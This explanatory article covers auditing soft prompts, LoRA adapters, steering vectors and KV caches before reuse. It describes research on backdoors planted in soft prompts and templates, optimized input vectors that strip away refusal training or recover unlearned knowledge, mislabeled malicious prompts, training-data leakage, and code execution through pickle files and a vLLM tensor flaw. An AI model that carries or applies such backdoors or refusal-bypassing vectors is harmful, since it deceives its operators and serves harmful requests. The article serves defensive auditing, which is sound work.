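# Auditing soft prompts and other unreadable AI artifacts before reuse

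## What soft prompts and similar artifacts are, and how they are shared

A soft prompt is a short list of learned number vectors that steers a language model roughly as a written prompt does. Software places the vectors before the user's text, and the model's output moves towards whatever the maker trained the vectors for, which may be a classification task, a writing style or a working procedure. Soft prompts are small, often a few hundred kilobytes, so people share them as files. Because they contain no words, recipients have to decide whether to attach them to a model without being able to read them first.

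Other files put the recipient in the same position. Adapters add small changes to a model's weights, steering vectors change its internal activations, and stored caches hold the model's processed form of some text. *Artifact* is the general term for a file of learned or computed numbers that changes what a base model does. The *base model* is the trained model that the file is attached to, and it stays unchanged. Auditing an artifact means examining it before reusing it.

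### From tokens to virtual tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a vector of numbers, in a table. Every embedding in a given model has the same length, usually written *d*, and *d* = 4,096 is common among models of around 8 billion parameters. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the only input to the model's layers is therefore a grid of *n* × *d* numbers.

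The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, but the layers accept any vector of *d* numbers. Someone writing an ordinary prompt can only choose rows from the table, but anyone with access to the model's input layer can insert vectors that are not in it.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) presents a training method that uses this opening.

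1. Create *m* vectors of dimension *d*. These are the *virtual tokens*, and together they form the soft prompt *P*. They can start as random numbers, as copies of the embeddings of common words or, for a classification task, as the embeddings of the possible answers.
2. Take a training example, which consists of an input text and the desired output *y*. Look up the embeddings *X* of the input as usual and put the virtual tokens in front, which gives a grid [*P*; *X*] of (*m* + *n*) × *d* numbers.
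3. Run the base model on this grid and compute the loss, −log Pr(*y* | [*P*; *X*]). The loss is large when the model gives the desired output a low probability.
4. Work backwards through the model to find how each number in *P* should move to reduce the loss. Update those numbers and nothing else. The model's own weights are frozen.
5. Repeat with further examples. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each.

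What comes out is *P*, and apart from a name and some settings *P* is the whole file.

The method works better on larger base models. Lester and colleagues tested it on T5, a family of Google models, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. On the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of 100 virtual tokens matched the results of retraining every weight in the model. Most of the smaller models needed more than one virtual token to do well, but using more than 20 improved results only slightly. The largest model did well with just one, so an auditor should not assume that a very short soft prompt is weak.

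### How much a soft prompt can store

A soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens, each a vector of length *d* = 4,096, contains 81,920 numbers in total. At 16 bits each, they take up 160 KiB and can store about 1.3 million bits.

Meta's Llama 3 models use a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Picking one token conveys log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits, so 20 ordinary tokens convey about 340 bits. The soft prompt also takes up 20 positions in the model's input, but it takes nearly 3,900 times as many bits to store.

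That ratio measures the most the file can hold, not how much of the space training has filled or how much of that the model can use. The last few digits of each number may have no effect on the output, and two quite different sets of vectors may produce the same behaviour. The arithmetic does show that almost no possible soft prompt matches the embeddings of a sentence number for number. A sentence with the same *effect* might still exist, and only experiments can settle that. Adapters have the same gap between capacity and content, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) treats the number of bits per trainable parameter as something to measure.

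Hobbyists who trained soft prompts came to think that the prompts held only modest usable content. According to the documentation of SillyTavern, a chat interface, soft prompts influence tone, word choice and formatting but supply no new information and do not compress a longer prompt. The community's *Soft Prompt Guide*, from February 2023, gives the example of a soft prompt trained on the Harry Potter books, which will make the model write in J. K. Rowling's manner about Harry and Hermione but will not contain the plot. These claims come from experience, not measurement, and probably reflect hobbyists' practice of training on megabytes of loosely related prose. Vectors trained to replace one particular text are a different case.

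### The related artifacts

A *prefix* is the artifact most similar to a soft prompt. Prefix tuning also trains vectors that are placed before the input, but it adds them at every layer of the model, while prompt tuning adds them only at the input layer. A prefix therefore contains many more numbers than a soft prompt of the same length, and most of them are in layers that have no token embeddings to compare them with.

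Stored caches hold vectors that a model uses to attend to earlier text. At each attention layer, the model computes two such vectors for every token, a key and a value. How closely a later token matches each key determines how much it draws from the corresponding value. A *KV cache* is a saved copy of these keys and values, which lets the operator reuse a text without processing it again. A *cartridge* has the same form, but its maker has trained the keys and values to stand in for a collection of documents. *Gist tokens* are a few special tokens into which a model has learned to condense a longer prompt, so that software can keep their activations and drop the prompt.

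An *adapter* works on the weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the base model multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model computes *Wx* + *BAx*, with *B* and *A* two thin matrices. For a square *W* with 4,096 rows and a LoRA of rank 16 (the shorter dimension of *B* and *A*), the thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers in total, against nearly 16.8 million in *W*. An operator can keep the adapter separate or permanently add *BA* into *W*. After a merge there is no separate artifact to inspect, which is a reason to do the audit beforehand. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that a KV cache computed under one adapter is generally invalid under another.

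A *steering vector*, which many people call a control vector, is a direction in the model's activations. The standard recipe needs pairs of texts, one showing some attribute and one lacking it. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, give it as

**v** = mean of **h**(*x*⁺) − mean of **h**(*x*⁻),

where **h** is the activation at a chosen layer for the last token of each text. During use, software adds α**v** to the activations at that layer, and the number α sets the strength. Twenty pairs were enough for their experiments. A variant that Willison, in *Representation Engineering*, describes uses prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad" and takes the main direction of variation in the resulting activations in place of the difference of means.

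| Artifact | Where it enters the model | Trained or computed | Is there a source text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Input layer, in place of token embeddings | Trained | Usually none, only training examples |
| Prefix | Every layer, ahead of the input | Trained | Usually none, only training examples |
| Gist tokens | Activations at a few special tokens | Computed, by a model trained to compress | Yes, the longer prompt |
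| KV cache | Keys and values in the attention layers | Computed | Yes, the exact text |
| Cartridge | Keys and values in the attention layers | Trained | Yes, a document collection, though the cartridge is no direct copy of it |
| LoRA adapter | Weight matrices | Trained, or generated by another network | Sometimes, such as a written skill; otherwise only training data |
| Steering vector | Activations at one or more layers | Usually computed | Only the contrasting texts; none of them states the vector's effect |

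The last column matters most to an auditor. Anyone who has the base model and the source text of a KV cache can recompute the cache and check whether it matches. But a soft prompt trained on examples has no source text, so the most its maker can provide is the training data.

### Who shares them

Hobbyists were sharing soft prompts within about two years of the method's publication. KoboldAI, a browser program for writing stories with language models, could load them as add-ons, for example to imitate the transcripts of a television show. A contributor, VE-FORBRYDERNE, released a free training notebook called *mtj-softtuner*, which refers users to the paper by Lester and colleagues for an explanation. The commercial service NovelAI had its own version, called "Modules".

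KoboldAI's developers declined to bundle soft prompts with the program because many were based on existing franchises and could attract copyright claims. Instead, they sent users to a Discord channel and a community mirror. Copyright is the only concern they raise about soft prompts in their notes, though they advise users to run userscripts (small programs that automate the interface) only if they trust the source or understand the scripts.

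Some of that collection survives in *Old_KoboldAI_Softprompt*, a backup of KoboldAI's known soft prompts for older models kept by the Hugging Face user ReXommendation. Its one-sentence description leaves out who trained the vectors and on what, and its licence is "unknown". One file, *gpt-j-davidbrin.zip*, takes up 312 kB, close to what 20 virtual tokens for the model GPT-J would need at 32 bits per number. Another, *percy_chatbot.zip*, is ten times as large. The file names suggest a science-fiction author and a chatbot character. Few people still run the models these prompts were made for, and sharing has since moved to other kinds of artifact.

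People share steering vectors on a modest scale. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, loads them with a single command-line option, which Debian's *llama-cli* manual page of January 2026 lists next to the equivalent option for adapters. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found ready-made vectors on Hugging Face for several well-known open models, but judged the ecosystem small compared with the sharing of whole models. One 2026 upload, gghfez's *Kimi K2.6 control vectors*, offers directions such as optimism versus nihilism for a large Chinese model. Its page showed 454 downloads in a month. The uploader withheld two vectors, including one for empathy versus sociopathy, because they had failed tests. Users who download the others get sample stories and pictures as evidence of what the vectors do.

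Most of the shared artifacts are adapters. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports "hundreds of thousands" of LoRAs on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public repository for models. In a census of 7,051 of them, covering seven base models, Kliukovkin found that 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows that using an adapter takes only two extra commands in a common library, and the main serving programs also support LoRA. Adapters are also heavily used in commercial services, at least for images. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 22.3% of requests to one production image-generation service used an adapter, drawn from a stock of 874.

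Many adapters on the Hub are unusable for the person who finds them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that six of 80 adapters, sampled at random from searches for two families of base model, passed a basic audit. The most common fault, found in 66% of the adapters that loaded, was a base model other than the one specified in the search. These adapters may be labeled correctly, since a search can return adapters for related models, but someone who attaches the first plausible result will often have the wrong file.

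### Written skills as vectors and adapters

The newest artifacts come from skills, the written procedures that operators commonly give to agents in a file named SKILL.md. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools. The skill's text goes into the prompt again at every step, which costs money and can crowd out other material. In 2026 several groups proposed replacing this readable text with numbers.

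*LatentSkill* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to turn a skill text into a LoRA adapter in one pass. The hypernetwork was trained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then on recorded solutions from a stronger model. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 74.3% of tasks in familiar settings with the generated adapters, compared with 52.9% with the same skills in the prompt. In unfamiliar settings, the success rates were 69.4% and 56.0%. The adapters also cut the model's input tokens by about 64%.

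*LatentSkill* lists as an advantage that a skill stored in an adapter is no longer exposed as plain text, since skills can contain proprietary procedures. But this also means that recipients can't check the skill by reading it. The adapter's effect also depends on the strength at which it is applied. Success in familiar settings peaked at 74.3% with the adapter at 0.6 of its full scale, but fell to 22.9% at 1.2, about half the rate without the adapter. An audit at one strength may therefore reveal little about how the adapter behaves at another.

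*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each skill. The base model answers sample requests with the full SKILL.md in its context, and the adapter then learns to reproduce those answers without it. Each adapter file takes up about 24 MB. On 210 software tasks, the model solved 65 with the adapters, 54 with the full skill texts and 59 with no skill. The six-task lead over no skill could easily be chance, so the stronger argument for the adapters is that they save tokens. Zhang and Qi call the written form of a skill "convenient and auditable".

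In *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, Jiang and Wang (2026) build on an earlier method called SoftSkill to compress a written spreadsheet skill into a soft prompt of eight virtual tokens. They train these vectors mainly on the few points in a solved task where the written skill changes the model's next step. With a separate soft prompt fitted to each task, the agent solved 35 of 61 tasks, compared with 32 using the written skill and 26 using neither. Those 61 appear to be the same tasks whose solutions were used for training, so the results from a single soft prompt shared by all tasks are more informative. The agent solved 103 of 280 tasks with the shared prompt, 118 with the written skill and 97 with neither, so the soft prompt kept some of the skill's benefit but lost most of it.

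None of these papers shows that compiled skills are widely shared in public. But people already share skills as text files, and if the more efficient compiled versions become popular, people will start sharing some skills in a form that users cannot check by reading.

### Who needs an audit, and what it has to answer

Three kinds of recipient must decide whether to accept an artifact. An individual downloader has the file and usually the base model, but has little time and knows little about the maker. A hub receives so many files from strangers that it can run only quick, automatic tests. Even a small error rate matters at that scale, since a test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless artifacts would flag 2,000 out of 200,000. A company that gets a file from a supplier is better placed, because it can ask for the training data and make the contract depend on the answer.

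All of them need answers to the same questions:

- **Is the file safe to open?** Some file formats can run code on the recipient's computer as soon as a program loads them, before any language model is involved.
- **What does the artifact contain?** It may carry a recoverable instruction, private text from its training material, or nothing that anyone can put into words.
- **What does it make the model do?** This covers the advertised use and also inputs that the maker never mentioned.

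An artifact that is safe to open may not work as labeled, and one that works as labeled may also have other effects. A steering vector can be a file of plain numbers that opens safely and formats text as labeled, but still weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed.

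## What a harmful or faulty artifact can do

The maker of a harmful artifact may have intended the harm, or may have trained the file carelessly and never noticed. A recipient can seldom tell which from the file alone, but the difference affects how to audit it. Ordinary tests have a fair chance of exposing a fault that nobody tried to hide, but a malicious maker can train the artifact to pass them.

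| Problem | How a malicious maker causes it | How it arises by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Trains the artifact to misbehave when the input contains a trigger | A word that happens to go with one answer in the training data acts like a trigger |
| Weakened refusals | Optimizes the artifact against the model's safety training | Training for an unrelated task wears the refusals down |
| Bias or shortcut | Trains in a slant on a chosen subject | The training data are lopsided, and the artifact picks up the imbalance |
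| Private training data | Usually no malice by the maker; the attacker is someone who obtains the file | The maker trains on confidential records and shares the result |
| Content that does not match the label | Publishes the artifact under a harmless description | The description is careless, or the user attaches the file to the wrong base model |

Code that runs on opening the file is a separate danger.

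### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Researchers judge a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behaviour, and by how accurate the prompt remains on ordinary inputs. An attacker needs high accuracy as well as a high success rate, because people are unlikely to keep a prompt that does its job badly.

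*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by a dishonest service provider. A customer uploads a few labeled examples and commissions a prompt, and the provider returns one that works but also contains a backdoor. Cai and colleagues tested the attack on RoBERTa-large, a text-understanding model from 2019, using two ways of training continuous prompts and five classification datasets with 16 training examples per class. Attack success rates ranged from 89.4% to 99.2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs ranged from 85.0% to 92.2%. Two of the older attacks they tested for comparison had higher success rates, but cut accuracy to around 50% on tasks with two possible answers, which anyone trying out the prompt would notice.

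*BadPrompt* is weaker evidence about shared soft prompts than its title suggests. Cai and colleagues optimized the language model's parameters as well as the prompt's, so their victim downloads a whole altered model. The experiments do not show whether a soft prompt alone can carry a backdoor into a base model that the attacker has not modified.

*PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) showed that a prompt can carry a backdoor even when the base model stays frozen. The attacker is a prompt engineer who supplies prompts to other companies and plants the backdoor before release. The paper tested BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA-7B on six datasets, using soft prompts of 10 to 32 virtual tokens and, for comparison, prompts made of ordinary tokens. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in every case, and more than 97% of the time with soft prompts. Compared with clean prompts, the backdoored ones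 lost less than 10% of ordinary accuracy, and the soft prompts lost less than the ordinary-token ones.

A recipient can't measure that loss without a clean version of the same prompt, which the attacker has no reason to supply. If the prompt reaches 85% accuracy, the recipient can't tell whether a clean one would have reached 92%. The recipient is also unlikely to guess the trigger, because LLaMA-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion triggers of only two tokens.

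In both papers the worst outcome is a wrong label. Backdoors have since spread to models that generate text. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers went from causing misclassification to making models produce fixed sentences or slanted text, and how a whole subject can now serve as the trigger. In one such attack, called virtual prompt injection, the attacker poisons a model's training data so that whenever a certain political figure comes up, the model writes as if the user had asked for a negative description. Ordinary users set off the trigger without knowing, and the input contains no strange word that might reveal it.

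Researchers have also studied attacks through other artifacts. *BadTemplate* (2026) hides instructions in the chat template, the text that formats a conversation before the model processes it. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and had success rates of up to 100% across six open and three closed models. Adapters can contain backdoors, and an attacker can tamper with a stored cache. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists compromised adapters, malicious model files and altered tokenizers as risks of the model supply chain.

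There is little recent work on soft prompts themselves. *BadSKP* (2026) deals with systems that compute soft prompts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. In a preliminary test on ten queries, instructions planted in the graph's text made systems with textual prompts refuse to answer, while systems with graph-derived soft prompts answered correctly. This result shows robustness only to planted text, and the paper's main subject is a backdoor attack on the systems that use graph-derived soft prompts. No published study seems to have repeated the *PoisonPrompt* experiment with a shared soft prompt on a current model. Soft prompts work better on larger models, so there is little reason to expect the attack to have become harder, but the 2023 success rates were not measured on the models people use in 2026.

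### Weakened refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with breaking into a computer network. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used four open models of about 7 billion parameters to test whether optimized input vectors can undo this training without changing the models' weights. On Llama 2, they fitted a single set of vectors to a quarter of a collection of harmful requests, and it worked on 93.6% of the rest. Retraining the model's weights to remove the refusals worked on 88.8% and took more memory.

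An answer counts as a success in these figures if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so some may have been useless to a wrongdoer. But the answers were fluent, and on three of the four models they scored significantly higher for toxicity than answers produced without the vectors.

Safety training may not carry over to soft prompts. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests written in words, so every input vector in the training examples is a row of the embedding table. Refusals do extend to new wordings, because similar texts produce similar activations inside the model. But the training loss does not determine the model's output for vectors that no text can produce, and those make up nearly all of the input space.

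Embedding space is also easier to search than text. Embeddings vary continuously, so an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which small changes make a refusal less likely. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because each edit replaces one word with another. For a single request, Schwinn and colleagues needed nine steps on average to get a compliant opening, about 10,000 times faster than comparable attacks that search for words. Those slower attacks often succeed too, so safety training also fails on some text inputs, though these are harder to find.

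The recipient of a doctored soft prompt may have no wish to misuse the model. The danger is greatest for an operator who installs a prompt advertised for a purpose such as customer service and then opens the service to the public. A soft prompt might also make a model unsafe without its maker intending harm. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users do not intend it. That evidence concerns changes to weights, so an auditor has to test whether a soft prompt trained on harmless data has the same effect.

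Optimized vectors can also bring back knowledge that developers have tried to delete. A version of Llama 2 retrained to forget Harry Potter answered 3.6% of 55 questions on the subject correctly, against 34.5% for the original model. With the vectors attached, it gave the right answer at least once in repeated attempts for up to 30.9% of the questions. Most of that gain probably comes from the repetition, since the model reached 27.8% without vectors when it was given 100 attempts at each question. The vectors made a clearer difference on a benchmark of invented facts, where they raised a measure of overlap with the deleted answers from below 0.3 to about 0.5.

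### Shortcuts, bias and wrong labels

The easiest way to lower the training loss may bypass the task. Suppose that 80% of the reviews used to train a soft prompt are positive. A prompt that makes the model answer "positive" every time will score 80% on test data with the same mix, but only 50% on a balanced set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found something similar when it trained prefixes on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had no knowledge of language. Accuracy was well above chance but barely better than always choosing the most common label, so the prefixes had apparently learned which label was most common.

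Real datasets contain subtler patterns, and researchers have found bias in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. A shortcut learned from the data can behave much like a backdoor. For example, if every complaint in the training data mentions the same company, the company's name may act as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

An attacker can deliberately mislabel an artifact even when it is plain text. *PARASITE* (2025) considers an attacker who uploads a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to a public collection under a name such as "History Tutor". The prompt makes the model answer most questions properly but give false information on a chosen few. The attacker needs to be able to query the model but doesn't need access to its weights. A careful user could read this prompt and become suspicious, whereas a soft prompt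 often has nothing readable except its name and description.

Accidental mismatches are probably more common, judging by how many adapters on public hubs belong to a different base model from the one the user searched for. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a mismatch on soft prompts in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*. They trained soft prompts on a two-layer model that imitates the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then attached them to Llama 2 without adjustment. The accuracy on four classification datasets was as follows.

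| Dataset | Llama 2 with no prompt | With the small model's prompt | With a prompt trained on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.7% | 55.3% | 94.8% |
| Tweet | 44.5% | 41.7% | 72.0% |
| Arisetv | 76.6% | 54.2% | 93.5% |
| MPQA | 53.1% | 33.0% | 92.4% |

The mismatched prompt performed worse than no prompt on all four, even though the models were closely related. The prompt's vectors are the right length for Llama 2, so software would not normally raise an error.

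### Private data in the vectors

An artifact can also harm the people whose records it was trained on. Anyone who obtains the file can attempt *membership inference*, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. This usually relies on overfitting, which tends to make a model more confident about its training examples than about new ones of the same kind. An attacker can train a similar prompt, find a confidence threshold that separates the records used to train it from other records, and apply that threshold to the original prompt. If a hospital trained a prompt only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

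Wu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested whether an attacker could tell if a given image had been used to train a prompt for an image classifier. Each prompt was a learned border of 69,840 numbers, placed around every picture to adapt a frozen model to a new task. On one dataset of faces, their best attack was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had trained the prompts for 1,000 passes over 2,000 images. The attacks worked better on prompts that had overfitted more, and overfitting increased with more passes or fewer images.

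Wu and colleagues also tested *property inference*, which means inferring facts about the training data as a whole. From the numbers in a prompt, they could tell whether 30% or 70% of the faces in its training data were male, with 72% to almost 100% accuracy depending on the dataset and model. They could always tell whether the maker had used 500 or 2,000 images. Adding random noise to a prompt before release gave reasonable protection against membership inference. But hiding the properties took so much noise that the prompts stopped working, and attackers who expected the noise could still infer the size of the dataset.

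Soft prompts for text seem to leak less on average. Wang and colleagues attacked soft prompts trained on RoBERTa-base, and their attack had an AUC of 0.561 on SST-2, meaning that it ranks a training record as more likely to be a member than an outside record 56.1% of the time. Training with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise, lowered the AUC to 0.526. The two studies differ in the kind of data, the size of the prompts and the attack, so the gap between 93% and 56% does not show that text is inherently safer. A low average can also hide a few unusual records that are easy to identify.

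POST is a system for using private data with someone else's model. The owner of the data trains a soft prompt on a small local copy of the model, and the provider of the large model then adapts the prompt using public data. Differential privacy matters because the prompt leaves the owner's computer, even though the records don't. In the best results on Llama 2, differential privacy reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 89.9% on SST-2 and from 87.4% to 80.2% on MPQA. A maker's claim to have used it is therefore plausible, since the method exists and works, often with only a modest loss of accuracy.

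### How far a few vectors can take a frozen model

Theorists have proved that prefixes can make a frozen model compute almost anything under some assumptions about the base model, and that prefixes are tightly limited under others.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) describes a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, in which a single virtual token can produce any sequence of *N* tokens. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, that makes *V*ᴺ possible outputs, whereas one ordinary token can select at most *V*. The virtual token's numbers encode the output, and the transformer's weights were set by hand to decode it. Trained models do not work this way, but a virtual token can still draw more outputs from them than an ordinary token can. In LLaMA-7B, trying each of the 32,000 tokens as a prompt gave 24,426 different completions, while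 an incomplete search over one virtual token found 46,812.

The limit comes from the way attention works. Let *tᵢ* be the output of an attention head at position *i* with no prefix. Adding one prefix vector *s* changes it to

*tᵢ*′ = *aᵢW*ᵥ*s* + (1 − *aᵢ*)*tᵢ*,

where *W*ᵥ is the head's fixed value matrix and *aᵢ* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to the prefix. The prefix takes some attention away from the user's text, but it reduces the attention to every word there by the same factor. If the head attended twice as much to one word as to another, it still does. All the prefix adds is a push in the direction *W*ᵥ*s*, which is the same whatever the text. A longer prefix offers more directions. Later layers can turn the push into more complicated effects, including some changes in what they attend to, but retraining the weights allows changes that a prefix cannot make.

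Petrov and colleagues tested what prefixes could make very small transformers do. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix achieved 0%. Another model had learned four tasks but had no indication of which one the user wanted. A prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, prefixes also combined two skills the model had already learned, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but failed to teach it a new counting task. A LoRA adapter with the same number of trainable parameters learned that task with 92% accuracy.

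Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view with a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks it has been given. A good prompt can identify a familiar task, but for some target tasks no prompt is enough without changing the model's weights.

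The most general positive results let the theorist choose the weights, the prefix length, or both. In a follow-up paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired. Each prefix vector marks a point on the sphere and the value to output near it, and attention blends the values of nearby points. The "pretrained" weights in the proof are "constructed rather than trained", and the prefix may have to be extremely long. On an eight-dimensional sphere, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the allowed error multiplies the length they prove sufficient by about 2³⁷⁸, though a much shorter prefix may work.

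Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, likewise proved universality, meaning that a suitable transformer can approximate a broad class of functions when given the right prompts. They also constructed datasets that no prompt of any length can make a given single-layer transformer memorize. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves universality for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and shows that the number of virtual tokens needed to memorize any dataset can grow exponentially with the required precision. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the transformers constructed in universality proofs do not reflect the pretrained models people use.

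Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, answer part of this objection by showing that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights is enough. For almost any such network and any reasonably smooth function, they can calculate a soft prompt that makes the network approximate the function. Their prompts also grow with the required accuracy, though far more slowly. For a typical smooth function of eight variables, halving the error bound takes about 32 times as many virtual tokens. The network takes one point as input and returns one number, which is a much simpler task than writing text.

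In *Probing via Prompting*, by contrast, prefixes trained on a random GPT-2 learned little more than the most common label. Hsu and Lai calculate their prompts directly and make them as long as necessary, while ordinary training has to find a short prefix by gradual improvement. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes the same point about the 2024 proof, which guarantees that a good prefix exists but not that training can find it. The evidence for a practical limit is also inconclusive, because Petrov and colleagues mostly tested toy models and say it is still unknown how far their limits apply to large ones.

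A soft prompt can do harm without teaching the model anything new. The base model can already produce a wrong label, a slanted paragraph or an answer to a request it normally refuses, and a backdoor only has to select these at the right moment. In their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues suggest that prompting may be unable to teach a model new harmful behaviour, but they take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them. A more capable base model has more of these skills for a prefix to bring out. The limit they describe also does not cover soft prompts placed after the user's text, which is where Schwinn and colleagues put theirs.

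## Opening the file safely

A soft prompt consists only of numbers, but a common way of saving numbers in Python produces a file that can also run commands.

### How a file of numbers can run code

Many makers of artifacts use PyTorch, a Python library for training and running neural networks. By default, its save command uses pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. One instruction imports a function by name from the software on the computer, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. A harmless file uses these instructions to rebuild a *tensor*, a grid of numbers. A malicious file can use them to call a function that runs system commands, with the attacker's command as the argument. Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and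 tells users never to load pickle data that could have come from an untrusted source.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved file is a ZIP archive. Its *data* folder contains the raw numbers, and a separate file, *data.pkl*, contains the pickle instructions for assembling them. Because pickle instructions can run code, loading a soft prompt may run code even if the file is almost entirely numbers.

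Attackers have already used this method. Rapid7, a security company, found several malicious PyTorch files in one Hugging Face account and described them in *From .pth to p0wned*. Two of the files made the computer download and run a script, which fetched a program that gave the attacker remote control. Each was only 495 bytes long, too small to hold even one virtual token of 4,096 numbers. But an attacker can also add a command to a working artifact, and file size is then little help in detecting it.

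Since version 2.6, PyTorch's load command has defaulted to a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which allows only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types. This blocks the usual attack, but researchers have found ways around it. GitHub's *PyTorch* advisory describes a flaw that let a file run code despite the setting. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes another, in which the loader did not check that the declared number of elements matched the data in the archive, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed this second flaw.

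According to the error message that appears when the restricted mode rejects a file, turning off the restriction will probably let the file load but can run arbitrary code. Someone in a hurry may turn it off anyway. A plain tensor loads with the restriction on, so a rejected soft prompt is a reason to stop.

### What safetensors leaves open

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a common text format for data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers, with no instructions for the loader to carry out. The listed positions must cover all the data without gaps, so nobody can hide a second file between the tensors. A 100 MB limit on the header keeps a malformed one from using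 up the computer's memory.

The format does not check the numbers, so they can include infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Even valid numbers can carry a backdoor. The maker can also write anything in the header's free-text section, including the name of the wrong base model.

Safetensors also protects only its own file, and a download often includes others. One may be a loading script, which is an ordinary program. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes Python code from a repository if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that public projects used this setting to load models that a scanner had flagged. It also cites research on configuration files that trigger code during loading, even when the model file is unaltered.

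A file named *requirements.txt* lists other packages to install, any of which may contain hostile code. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) counted 31 such files in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. A soft prompt needs no code of its own, so the recipient can take the tensor file, read the settings as text and leave the rest.

### A malformed tensor: CVE-2025-62164

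vLLM, a program that many operators use to serve language models, had a flaw (CVE-2025-62164) in its handling of prompt embeddings, the vectors it can accept in place of text. A recipient who sends a downloaded soft prompt to a vLLM server puts the file through the code that contained the flaw.

GitHub's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) includes that code, which took three steps:

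1. Load the user's tensor with PyTorch, using `weights_only=True`.
2. Check that the result is a tensor and that its numbers are of an accepted 16- or 32-bit type.
3. Call `to_dense()`, which turns a sparse tensor into an ordinary one.

A sparse tensor saves space by listing only some entries, usually the nonzero ones, with their positions. To convert it to a dense tensor, PyTorch reserves memory for the full grid and writes each value at its listed position. If a file declares a grid of 20 × 4,096 but lists a value for row 5,000, PyTorch writes that value outside the reserved memory, over whatever is there. This can crash the server, and an attacker who chooses the positions and values carefully may be able to run code on it.

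PyTorch can check for impossible positions, but this check was off by default. The PyTorch 2.8.0 release notes list skipping it when loading sparse tensors as a performance improvement.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* lists the affected versions as 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10, because an attacker could reach the flaw over a network and needed no action from the victim. Red Hat describes the attack as requiring no login, but scores it as requiring a low level of access. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* record listed no known exploitation as of 24 November 2025.

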